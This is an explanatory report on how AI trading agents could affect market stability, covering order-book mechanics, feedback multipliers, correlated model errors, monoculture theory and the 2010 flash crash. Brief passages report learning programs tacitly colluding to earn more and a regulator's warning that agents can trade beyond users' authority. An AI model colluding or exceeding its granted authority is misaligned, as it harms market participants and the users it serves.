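# Market Stability When AI Agents Do Much of the Buying and Selling

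## How prices form, and what an AI trader changes

Market stability is a market's capacity to keep working through a shock, such as a burst of selling or a piece of bad news. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) distinguished stable systems, which absorb shocks, from unstable ones, which amplify them. The outcome depends on how traders react. For a long time those traders were people, who were later joined by programs that followed written instructions. They now also include AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one.

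Ordinary investors can already use AI trading agents. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from a customer's account within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the brokerage Robinhood was offering agents to millions of users, who choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect that large numbers of these agents would have on a market depends on how the market turns orders into a price.

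### One small order book

Gould, Porter and colleagues estimate in *Limit order books* (2010) that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which is a list of every order still waiting for a counterpart. Each buy order, or bid, states a quantity and the most the buyer will pay. Each sell order, or offer, states a quantity and the least the seller will accept. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread. The point halfway between them, the mid price, is roughly what people mean by "the price".

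Gould and colleagues give an example of an order book in which the highest bid is $1.50 and the lowest offer is $1.53. Buyers want two lots at $1.50 (a lot is the smallest amount the market trades), one lot at $1.49 and more at $1.48. A trader then sells four lots at once. The exchange's matching program fills the order from the highest bid down, selling two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48. The highest remaining bid is $1.48.

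| | Highest bid | Lowest offer | Spread | Mid price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 | $1.515 |
| After a sale of four lots at any price | $1.48 | $1.53 | $0.05 | $1.505 |
| After an offer of four lots at $1.50 or better | $1.49 | $1.50 | $0.01 | $1.495 |

In the last row, the seller refuses anything under $1.50. This seller sells two lots and leaves the other two in the book as the new lowest offer, which pulls the mid price down further than the hurried sale did. In both cases the price fell because the order was larger than the quantity wanted at the best bid, although nobody had learned anything new about the asset's fundamental value, meaning what it is worth given the payments it will bring.

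Price impact is how far the price moves per unit of net buying or selling. In the hurried sale, the mid price dropped one cent for four lots, an impact of a quarter of a cent per lot. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much. Economists find it hard to measure with one number. Gould and colleagues repeat a well-known division of it into tightness (how little it costs to buy and then sell again right away), depth (how large an order must be to move the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a shock that carried no information).

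Depth matters most in a crisis. *Liquidity Crisis, Granularity of the Order Book and Price Fluctuations* (2009) contrasts a full book, where orders sit at nearly every price, with a crisis book that has a few orders and wide gaps between them. Suppose the book above instead held bids for single lots at $1.50, $1.44, $1.37, $1.29 and $1.20. The same four-lot sale would use up the first four bids and lower the best bid by a fifth, from $1.50 to $1.20, instead of by two cents.

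In normal times, market makers place many of the orders in an order book. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's short definition, *Market Maker*, describes a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at a public price. A market maker who buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 keeps the three cents. In return, the firm runs two risks: the price may fall while it is holding stock, and the person selling to it may know something it doesn't. Both risks grow when prices are volatile, so a careful market maker then widens the spread or stops quoting. Fast trading firms had taken over most market making in shares and futures by the time of the Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012), a British study of an earlier generation of automated trading. Those firms held little capital and had no obligation to keep quoting under stress.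 Liquidity supplied this way is plentiful on most days but may disappear when traders need it.

### What outsiders learn from a price

A trader who sells shares may need cash for a deposit on a house or may have heard that the company is in trouble, and someone who sees only the price cannot tell which. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Some traders pay to research an asset, and when their research points to a high return they buy, which raises the price. The others see only the price, and when it rises they infer, correctly on average, that somebody has good news. They learn only part of that news, because the supply of the asset also varies and moves the price for unrelated reasons.

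Markets need prices that reveal only part of what traders know. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could learn the findings from the price, and without research the price would have nothing to reveal. Price discovery, the process by which trading moves the price towards fundamental value, therefore relies on some traders profiting from information that others don't have.

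People who never trade also use market prices. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) collects examples. A manager announces a bid for another company, sees the market react badly, and cancels. Credit-rating agencies and bank regulators watch share prices closely. Futures prices have even improved on meteorologists' weather forecasts. The manager probably knows more about the firm than any single speculator does, but many speculators each know something the manager doesn't, about a competitor or about demand, and the price combines what they know. An inaccurate price can therefore lead to a bad investment or a wrongly refused loan.

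Pooling works only if the pieces differ. Take traders whose estimates of an asset's value each miss by about ten cents. If the misses are independent, the high ones cancel the low ones, and the average of 10,000 estimates misses by about a tenth of a cent. Now let the misses share a common part. For *N* traders with a typical miss of *σ* and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the average typically misses by

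σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With a correlation of 0.25, that comes to five cents, and adding more traders does not reduce it. A market price is more complicated than an average, but it too keeps correlated errors, the mistakes many traders make in the same direction at the same time. Trade also shrinks when traders are too alike. In the model of Grossman and Stiglitz, people trade because their beliefs differ, so the market grows thin when almost everyone is informed or almost nobody is.

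### Loops that correct and loops that amplify

When a trade changes a price, the change can lead to more trades, creating a feedback loop. The loop is correcting if the new trades push the price back, and amplifying if they push it further in the same direction.

Supermarket queues correct themselves. When one line gets long, arriving shoppers join another, and the lines even out with nobody in charge. On London's Millennium Bridge, soon after it opened, people's reactions made the problem worse. The deck swayed slightly, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and the adjusted steps made it sway more. *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies* (Zigrand, Shin and Beunza, 2011), a paper for the British study of computer trading, cites an estimate that this took 156 people. With fewer on the bridge, their uneven steps cancelled out and the problem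 didn't appear.

Markets contain both loops. Hall distinguishes value traders, who buy what looks cheap and so pull the price back towards fundamental value, from flow traders, who study the flow of orders. A flow trader who expects more selling to push the price down further will sell an asset that is already too cheap.

A stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, is the simplest example of an order that amplifies a price move. Suppose one investor has a stop-loss at $1.48 in the book above, another at $1.46 and a third at $1.43. The four-lot sale triggers the $1.48 order, which uses up the bids below and triggers the next order, and this continues for as long as each sale is big enough to push the price to the next level. Zigrand and colleagues describe a similar loop among market makers, whose programs widen spreads when prices become volatile.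 Trades then bounce between prices that are further apart, which the programs register as more volatility.

Variety among traders protects a market when it puts them on opposite sides of a trade, but does much less when they differ only in how soon they will make the same trade. Zigrand and colleagues use a model of a riot to show how a varied crowd can be less stable than a uniform one. If each of a thousand people will join only once 20 others are rioting, nobody starts. If ten people riot regardless, ten more join when they see ten, another ten when they see 20, and so on, the whole crowd ends up rioting. Stop-loss orders set at different prices can work the same way, with each round of selling pushing the price down far enough to trigger the next.

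Firms with different views can also end up selling the same assets when prices fall. Many banks cap their estimated loss on a bad day. A fall in prices brings the banks taking the most risk to their caps first, which forces them to sell the same risky assets. Their selling lowers prices enough to bring the next group to their caps.

### Three kinds of automated trader

Most automated trading so far has used programs with fixed rules. Some split a pension fund's large order into small pieces over a day, some quote prices as market makers, and some carry out stop-losses. People write these rules and others can read them, but the programs can still be unsafe in combination. In one account of the US flash crash of 2010 (a flash crash is a steep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes), a program sold faster as trading volume rose, while fast traders raised the volume by reselling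 to each other.

A second kind of AI trader learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, explains a common version, Q-learning. The program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each possible action in each market situation. After each trade, it blends the result into the matching entry. For example, if the entry is a gain of 10 cents, the trade loses 20 cents, and new results have a weight of one tenth, the entry falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 cents. (The full method also counts the expected value of the situation that the trade leads to.) The program usually picks the action with the highest entry but occasionally tries another, and does so less often as the table becomes reliable.

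A person gives the program a goal and some settings, and the program learns its own strategy. In simulations by Goldstein and two colleagues, learning programs came to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, and earned more as a result, although nobody had programmed them to do this and they had no way to communicate. Testing each program alone would miss this, because what a program learns depends on the other programs it meets, which are also learning.

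The newest kind is the language-model trader. A large language model receives a written description of the market, perhaps some news and the user's instructions, and produces a decision that other software turns into an order. Trading programs have scanned headlines for years, but they looked for coded tags and applied a rule to each. A language model accepts any text, so a rumour, a sarcastic post or a loosely worded request from its owner can lead to a trade. The News International reported that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, has warned that agents can act beyond the authority their users gave them. Although a person writes the instructions, nobody writes the strategy here either. It comes from the model's training on enormous amounts of text, most of which had nothing to do with the trade in question.

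Human investors each make their own judgments, but the millions of Robinhood customers who hand the job to an agent are choosing between the models of two companies. If one of those models tends to misread a certain kind of announcement, every account that uses it is exposed to the same misreading on the same morning. This is the correlated case in the arithmetic above.

Hall expects learning systems in professional trading to drift the same way. Money flows to whichever approach performs best, and once the industry agrees on the best design, there is little reason to fund a different one. He calls this an intuition and allows that AI traders could turn out as diverse as human ones. They might, since customers have different holdings, horizons and appetites for risk, and the same model given different instructions will often produce different orders. It is harder to say whether those differences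 would persist when every agent receives the same alarming headline, and that probably matters more than how varied the orders look on an ordinary day.

### Calm times and breakdowns

The main questions about AI agents' effect on markets are whether they make prices more accurate in calm times and whether they make breakdowns more likely or more severe.

AI traders could make markets both more efficient and more fragile. The Government Office for Science reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about an earlier generation of trading programs. It found that spreads had narrowed, trading had become cheaper and prices more efficient, but the potential for sudden illiquidity had grown. The study found no direct evidence that high-speed trading had raised volatility in general, but found that self-reinforcing loops could cause serious instability in particular circumstances. The Bank of England's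 *Financial Stability in Focus* says that wider use of AI in trading could make markets more efficient, but could also lead firms into similar positions that they would all try to leave together under stress.

Bond and colleagues distinguish a price that correctly forecasts a firm's value from a price that helps someone make a decision. In one model they describe, speculators don't research a possible investment, so the firm learns nothing from the market and doesn't invest. The share price correctly reflects that nothing will happen, which makes it a perfect forecast but useless to the manager who wanted to know whether to invest. AI agents that are excellent at predicting prices could therefore make prices better forecasts without adding much of the knowledge that people outside the market rely on.

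Market breakdowns are harder to study than the accuracy of prices, because they are rare and the feedback loops behind them leave little trace beforehand. Zigrand and colleagues stress that the links between traders can be undetectable for long periods and then take hold abruptly past some threshold, as the bridge's sway did. A long run of orderly trading by AI agents would therefore be good evidence about their effect on everyday prices, but rather weak evidence about what they will do in a crash.

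## What economic theory predicts

Because crashes are rare, economists also study them with models, which are simplified markets with a few kinds of trader, small enough to solve with algebra. Most of these models predate AI agents. Economists use them to explain why well-informed traders usually make prices more accurate, and why a market full of such traders can still fall much further than the news justifies.

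### Price impact and competition

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied how quickly private information gets into a price. In the simplest version of his model, which has one round of trading, an insider knows what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts that carry no information about its fundamental value. Market makers see only the total of all the orders and set one price, at which they take the other side. Competition drives their average profit to zero, so the price is their best estimate of the asset's value given that total.

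Suppose everyone expects an asset to be worth $50, give or take $4 (one standard deviation), and the noise traders' orders typically add up to 1,000 shares bought or sold. Kyle showed that the price then moves in proportion to net buying. Each share moves it by

λ = ½ × (typical surprise in value) / (typical noise trading),

which here is ½ × 4/1,000, or 0.2 cents. The insider's best plan is to buy 250 shares for every dollar by which $50 is too low. If the asset is really worth $54, the insider buys 1,000 shares, which pushes the price up to $52 on average and earns $2,000. Buying 1,500 shares would push the price to $53 and earn only $1,500. Buying 500 shares would also earn $1,500, because the larger profit on each share wouldn't make up for the smaller order.

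The market makers know the insider's and the noise traders' orders vary by equal amounts. When they see net buying of 1,000 shares, they estimate that 500 came from the insider. An insider who buys 500 shares must think the asset is worth $2 more than expected, so the market makers set the price at $52. Price impact is what market makers charge for the risk of trading with someone who knows more than they do. If noise trading halved, price impact would double to 0.4 cents a share.

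In a model with one round of trading, half of the insider's information reaches the price. With many rounds, the insider trades gradually to avoid revealing the information, and all of it has reached the price by the end.

With several informed traders, the price gets closer to the truth. Each one who buys another share raises the price for all of them but bears only part of that cost, so together they buy more than a single insider would. Extending Kyle's algebra to *N* traders who all know the value, the error variance left in the price is 1/(*N* + 1) of what it was before trading. When the asset is worth $54, the example becomes:

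| Informed traders | Price impact per share | Shares they buy in total | Average price | Their total profit | Typical error left in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 cents | 1,000 | $52.00 | $2,000 | $2.83 |
| 4 | 0.16 cents | 2,000 | $53.20 | $1,600 | $1.79 |
| 9 | 0.12 cents | 3,000 | $53.60 | $1,200 | $1.26 |

How quickly private information reaches prices depends on whether the informed traders know the same things. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews models with many rounds of trading. When several insiders have the same information, they race to trade on it, and the price reflects it almost at once. When each has different information, trading aggressively reveals it to rivals, so they all hold back and wait for the others to move. AI agents that run on the same model and read the same company filings are closer to the insiders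 who race.

Informed traders also have to compete. If four of them acted as one, the price would stop at $52, as in the top row. The learning programs in simulations by Goldstein and his colleagues moved partway toward acting as one, which made prices less informative and markets less liquid.

### How a fall feeds on itself

In the one-round version of Kyle's model, nobody sells because the price has fallen. In real markets, people and programs do, and a short sum shows how much that matters. Suppose the price falls by $1, and every dollar of decline triggers sales that lower the price by a further *k* dollars. The first dollar causes a fall of *k*, which causes a fall of *k* × *k*, and so on. The total is

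1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

With *k* = 0.5, the falls of $1, 50 cents, 25 cents and so on add up to $2. With *k* = 0.9, they add up to $10. With *k* at 1 or above, each fall is at least as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit. The price then keeps falling until the forced sellers have nothing left to sell, or until someone outside the loop buys or halts trading.

The multiplier *k* is the number of shares sold for each dollar the price falls, times the price impact of each share. If stop-loss orders and similar rules release 250 shares per dollar, and each share moves the price by 0.2 cents, *k* is 0.5. If the order book is thinner and each share moves the price by 0.36 cents, the same rules give a *k* of 0.9, and the same bad news causes a fall five times as large. An impact of 0.4 cents per share would raise *k* to 1.

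Buyers who think the asset has become cheap reduce *k*. If they buy 200 shares for each dollar the price falls while the rules trigger sales of 250, net sales are only 50 shares, so *k* drops to 0.1 and the total fall is $1.11.

The same rise in *k* has a larger effect when *k* is already high. Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the fall from $1.11 to $1.25, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the fall from $5 to $10. A gradual spread of agents that sell into declines could therefore go unnoticed for a long time before it makes price falls much larger.

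### Why market makers step back

When prices are volatile, market makers offer to trade less, and each trade then moves the price more. In Grossman and Miller's 1988 model, this happens because buyers and sellers arrive at different times, and market makers bear the risk of holding the asset in between.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) adds limits on market makers' money. Traders borrow to buy, but they have to put up part of the price themselves. Lenders set this part, called the margin, high enough to cover a bad loss. Lenders who don't know the asset's fundamental value judge the risk from recent price moves, so they raise the margin when the price falls.

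In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, an asset that traded at $130 is now worth $120. Customers want to sell 30 shares, and the traders who might buy them have $900. If the price settles at $120, the margin is about $30 a share, and $900 is just about enough. If the price drops to $100, the margin rises to about $44, and the same money supports only 20 shares. After the same news, the price can therefore settle at either $120 or about $94. At $94, high margins keep buyers away, which in turn keeps margins high. If the traders lose $150 on something unrelated, their remaining $750 covers only about 25 shares at the lower margin, and the price can no longer settle at $120.

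Brunnermeier and Pedersen also work out how far the price falls once traders are short of money. For each dollar that the traders lose, it falls by

1 / (c·m − g·x − h)

dollars. Here *m* is the margin per share, *c* is how many fewer shares customers sell for each dollar the price drops, and *x* is the number of shares that the traders hold. The other two terms produce feedback: *g* is how much the margin rises for each dollar the price drops, and *h* is how many shares the traders already held when the trouble started.

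If *c* = 2 and *m* = $30, each dollar the traders lose lowers the price by 1/60 of a dollar, or 1.7 cents, without feedback. If they already held 20 shares, they also lose money on those shares as the price falls, and the drop becomes 1/40 of a dollar, or 2.5 cents. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral. In a margin spiral, the traders held nothing beforehand, but the margin on each of the 20 shares they now hold rises by $1 for each dollar the price falls, and the drop is again 2.5 cents. With both spirals at once, the drop is 1/20 of a dollar, or 5 cents. Each spiral alone has a *k* of one third and multiplies the fall by 1.5, but together they have a *k* of two thirds and multiply it by 3.

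They cite evidence of both pressures from the crash of October 1987. By the end of trading on October 19, thirteen market-making firms on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left. That month, the margin on one futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

Because traders use one pool of capital for many assets, a shortage of capital reduces liquidity in all of them at once. Liquidity falls most in the riskiest assets because they require the largest margins.

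Margins can also stabilise a market. A lender who knows that the price is below fundamental value expects the buyer to profit when it recovers, and can safely ask for less margin as the price falls. To do this, lenders must be able to tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news. Software that did so quickly and reliably would weaken the margin spiral, while software that treated every sharp fall as bad news would strengthen it.

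Liquidity can also run out when everyone has plenty of money. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) models traders who disagree about how good each other's information is. The more they disagree, the more liquid the market, and if they disagree too little, they don't trade at all. Each trader moves gradually towards the position they want. Someone who trades faster than this temporarily raises price impact, which can cause a flash crash. Agents that share a model probably disagree less, so by this reasoning they would make a market less liquid even if none of them had a cash limit.

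### When informed traders ride a trend

The insider in Kyle's model always pushes the price towards fundamental value. In 1990, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that informed traders can push the price away from fundamental value if enough other people buy simply because the price has been rising.

Suppose that tomorrow everyone will learn good news worth $1 a share. For every dollar that the price rises today, trend followers will buy enough tomorrow to push it up by another *k* dollars. If nobody knows the news early, the price doesn't move today, so trend followers don't buy tomorrow. The price rises by $1 tomorrow and stays there.

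Now let some traders learn the news today. If they raised the price by just $1, the trend followers would push it to 1 + *k* tomorrow, so it pays to buy more today. They stop when today's rise, *P*, already equals tomorrow's, which means that *P* = 1 + *kP*, or

P = 1/(1 − k).

With *k* = 0.5, the same multiplier makes the price jump by $2 on news worth $1. The informed traders sell to the trend followers the next day, and the price later falls back by $1. Other investors see that the asset is overpriced and sell some, but they are too cautious to sell enough to stop the rise.

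In this model, adding well-informed, rational traders makes the price less accurate, whereas in Kyle's it makes the price more accurate. The difference comes from the uninformed traders, who trade at random in Kyle's model and react to past prices in this one. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) also notes that the two traditions disagree about whether anyone should trust the flow of orders as information.

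A market with AI agents could resemble either model. An agent that estimates what a company is worth behaves like Kyle's insider, but an agent told to buy whatever is going up is a trend follower, and others can profit from anticipating its trades. Some of Goldstein's learning programs came to do so without instruction.

### Errors that don't average out

Kyle's informed traders know the truth, but real ones have only estimates. As the dollar example earlier in the report showed, the errors that traders have in common survive averaging. The same result in terms of variance is easier to work with. If each of *N* agents has an error variance of *s*, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

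(1 − ρ)s/N + ρs.

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. The second, *ρs*, does not, so it sets a floor under the error. With *s* = 1:

| Number of agents | Variance if ρ = 0.5 | Variance if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand agents' estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and a million agents would be no better. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten independent agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to trading agents. It splits each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards fundamental value and a remainder. Adding agents can't reduce the variance of the average remainder below a floor, which was about half of one model's variance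 in the paper's tests of seven language models.

Using several models lowers the floor but does not remove it. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between agents on the same model and 0.2 between agents on different models. The floor is then 0.5 if all agents use one model, 0.35 if they are split evenly between two, and 0.26 if they are split evenly among five. It never falls below 0.2, however many models there are.

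The errors of different AI models may cancel out less when agents on one model do more of the trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five on each of three models. They raised one model's share of the orders from 17.5% to 57.4% by changing only the wording of a layoff announcement. In their simple pricing model, each AI model's error affects the price in proportion to its share of the agents who actually trade. If one model overvalues a share by $3, another undervalues it by $3, and the third is right, the errors cancel when all three trade equally. If the model that overvalues the share supplies 57.4% of the trading and the other two split the rest, the average error is about $1.08, a change that a regulator could not detect by counting the models in use.

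Agents with different opinions can also sell together if they follow the same automatic rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models the clients of many AI wealth advisers, all of which run the same kind of risk check on shared data. In this model, spreading the clients over more AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the automatic rules less alike did. This makes sense because *k* depends on how many shares a price fall brings to market, not on which company's model sends the order.

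When agents share accurate judgements, prices move quickly to the right level. Only shared mistakes are a problem, and the same group of agents can have both. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) predicts that growing use of AI improves price discovery but worsens flash crashes at an increasing rate.

### When everyone picks the better model

Traders may share a model even if doing so is risky and all of them would be better off avoiding it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed why in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

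In one example, two firms each want to hire one candidate, and they pick in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get the first choice from an independent ranking, or the second choice if the other firm had already hired the first.

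The proof starts from an algorithm that is better than the human evaluators by a carefully chosen amount. It is just good enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan then compare three situations:

- If both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as a firm that uses a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. This follows from how they chose the accuracy.
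- A firm with a human evaluator does worse against a rival with the algorithm than against a rival with another human evaluator, because the algorithm's user is more likely to take the best candidate first.
- Both firms are therefore worse off when both use the algorithm than when neither does.

If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, whatever the other does. Both firms still end up worse off, even without a shock or breakdown.

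The result requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better when its rival is less accurate. Both conditions hold in some but not all standard models of ranking errors. In one common model, sharing a ranking does no harm.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

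*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their sources of hiring advice selfishly, the hires are still worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms, as long as each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

That guarantee doesn't carry over to trading, because it assumes that no hire costs more than it brings in, whereas trades can lose money. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already shown that without this assumption, sharing an algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

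Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture in general. They accept one objection, that a variety of algorithms can pool more information than a single algorithm of similar quality. They note that combining the varied algorithms into one could work at least as well, but they doubt that this is practical. A market price already does some of this combining, but only when the trading agents use different algorithms.

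Trading resembles hiring in one way, since two traders can't both buy the same cheap offer, just as two firms can't hire the same person. The trader who arrives second pays more, and this higher price also discourages the next buyer, an effect the hiring model lacks. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, language-model agents crowded together on the first day as heavily as theories that assume fixed conditions would predict. Prices, capacity and ratings then responded, and whether the crowding lasted depended on the market's rules, not on the mix of models.

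### Where learning agents break the assumptions

Kyle, De Long and his co-authors, and Kleinberg and Raghavan all reason about an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In Kyle's market, the market makers set the price impact knowing how the insider trades, and the insider chooses an order knowing the price impact. Programs that learn by trial and error start without knowing either, and their rivals are learning at the same time.

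According to Goldstein, economists have not established what an equilibrium is for large reinforcement-learning algorithms that interact, so they can't derive the outcome on paper. He and his colleagues use simulations instead.

*ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) tests Kyle's theory by placing a learning insider and learning market makers in an extended version of his market. Such programs may not reach an equilibrium, so the researchers looked for behaviour that had stopped changing. When they restricted the programs' strategies, information entered the price gradually, as Kyle predicted. Programs allowed more flexible strategies exploited each other's predictable behaviour and kept departing from the theory. Kyle's result is therefore a reasonable first guess for learning traders with simple strategies, but less reliable for more capable agents.

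Several of Kyle's other assumptions are also doubtful for AI agents:

- **Market makers compete their profits away.** Learning market makers might settle for less competition, as the traders in Goldstein's simulations did. Spreads and price impact would then be larger than the formula predicts.
- **Noise is independent of everything else.** Orders that result from one model's misreading look like noise but all go the same way. The market makers will treat part of this buying or selling as information and move the price to match.
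- **The insider doesn't mind risk.** Kyle found that extra noise leaves prices no less accurate, because the insider trades more against it. He added that this would fail with a cautious insider. An agent whose owner has set a strict loss limit is cautious in this sense.
- **Traders maximise profit.** A language-model trader does what its training and instructions lead it to do. The wording of an announcement changed which models traded in Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments, although the agents' money and goals were the same.

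The multiplier and the correlated-error floor are more robust, because they are arithmetic and don't assume anyone is rational or the market is in equilibrium. If each dollar of decline leads to another 90 cents, an initial $1 decline grows to $10, whether people, fixed rules or language models are selling. But using these results requires measuring *k* and *ρ*, and both change. Agents that lost money by selling late in one crash may learn to sell earlier in the next, which raises *k*. The order book also thins out during a crash, so an estimate of *k* from an ordinary day is likely to be too low. The correlation between agents' errors, *ρ*, probably rises when they all read the same false report.

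## Investigations of past automated crashes

To measure how strongly a fall in prices leads to further falls, investigators need records from a real crash. The best-documented one happened in the United States on May 6, 2010. The main share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within a few minutes in the afternoon, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together and published their findings that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited version of their summary.

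### The fall, minute by minute

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 2.5%. Many investors bet on the whole share market, or protect themselves against its moves, with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

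At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. (The regulators did not name the company, though many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.) It used a program that aimed to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

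The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, as it often does. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes on May 6.

High-speed trading firms, which buy and sell constantly and avoid holding much, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading. The fund company's program counted all of this as volume and sold faster.

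The feedback multiplier *k* gives a rough idea of how dangerous this loop could become. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times in the next minute, counting the first sale. Volume rises by *n* contracts, so the program sells another 0.09*n*, and *k* is 0.09*n*, counted here in contracts instead of dollars. If the first buyer keeps the contract, *k* is 0.09 and the feedback hardly matters. If the contract changes hands five times, *k* is 0.45. At eleven times, *k* is 0.99, and each minute's sales cause almost as many in the next.

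The regulators' figures suggest that the program sold less than its 9% rule required. If 140,000 contracts were a third of the total, about 420,000 traded in those minutes, and 9% of that is about 38,000. The program sold only about 35,000 in the 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. It based its sales on the previous minute's volume while volume was rising, which would explain some of the gap. The feedback loop was probably weaker than the rule alone implies.

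Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In those seconds the price fell another 1.7%, to 1,056 index points, bringing the drop since 2:41 to more than 5%. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the morning's level. The fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

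At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange's software checks whether waiting stop orders would trigger one another and move the price by more than a set amount (then six index points for the E-mini). If so, it stops all trades for a few seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the reopening price. When the E-mini reopened at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

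The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold 35,000 contracts during the 13 minutes of the fall, then the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The speed of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself, since faster selling did little damage once buyers had come back.

### How the fall reached individual shares

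Arbitrage traders look for the same asset selling at two prices, then buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. As E-minis fell, these traders bought them and sold either SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, or the shares themselves. This gave the E-mini some buyers but moved the selling into the share market, and SPY fell by more than 6%.

At about 2:45, many of the programs that quote prices for individual shares stopped. Their owners had set them to pause after unusually large price moves so that a person could check what was happening. Several firms told the regulators they had worried that the prices were bad data or that the firm was close to its loss limits. Because everything was falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market. Others traded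 by hand but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Selling continued in the meantime, including from small investors' stop-loss orders. Dealers who usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. Market makers had to keep quoting both a bid and an offer, and some did so with placeholder quotes, such as a bid of one cent. Once the real orders were gone, trades went through at the placeholder prices, some at a cent or less a share and others at $100,000.

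Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority agreed to cancel these trades. Trades closer to the 2:40 price stood, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for $17 did not get it back.

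Firms left the market partly because they expected exchanges to cancel some trades and could not tell which ones. Suppose a firm buys a share at $15 during the panic and sells it a minute later for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and must buy one at the recovered price of $40.

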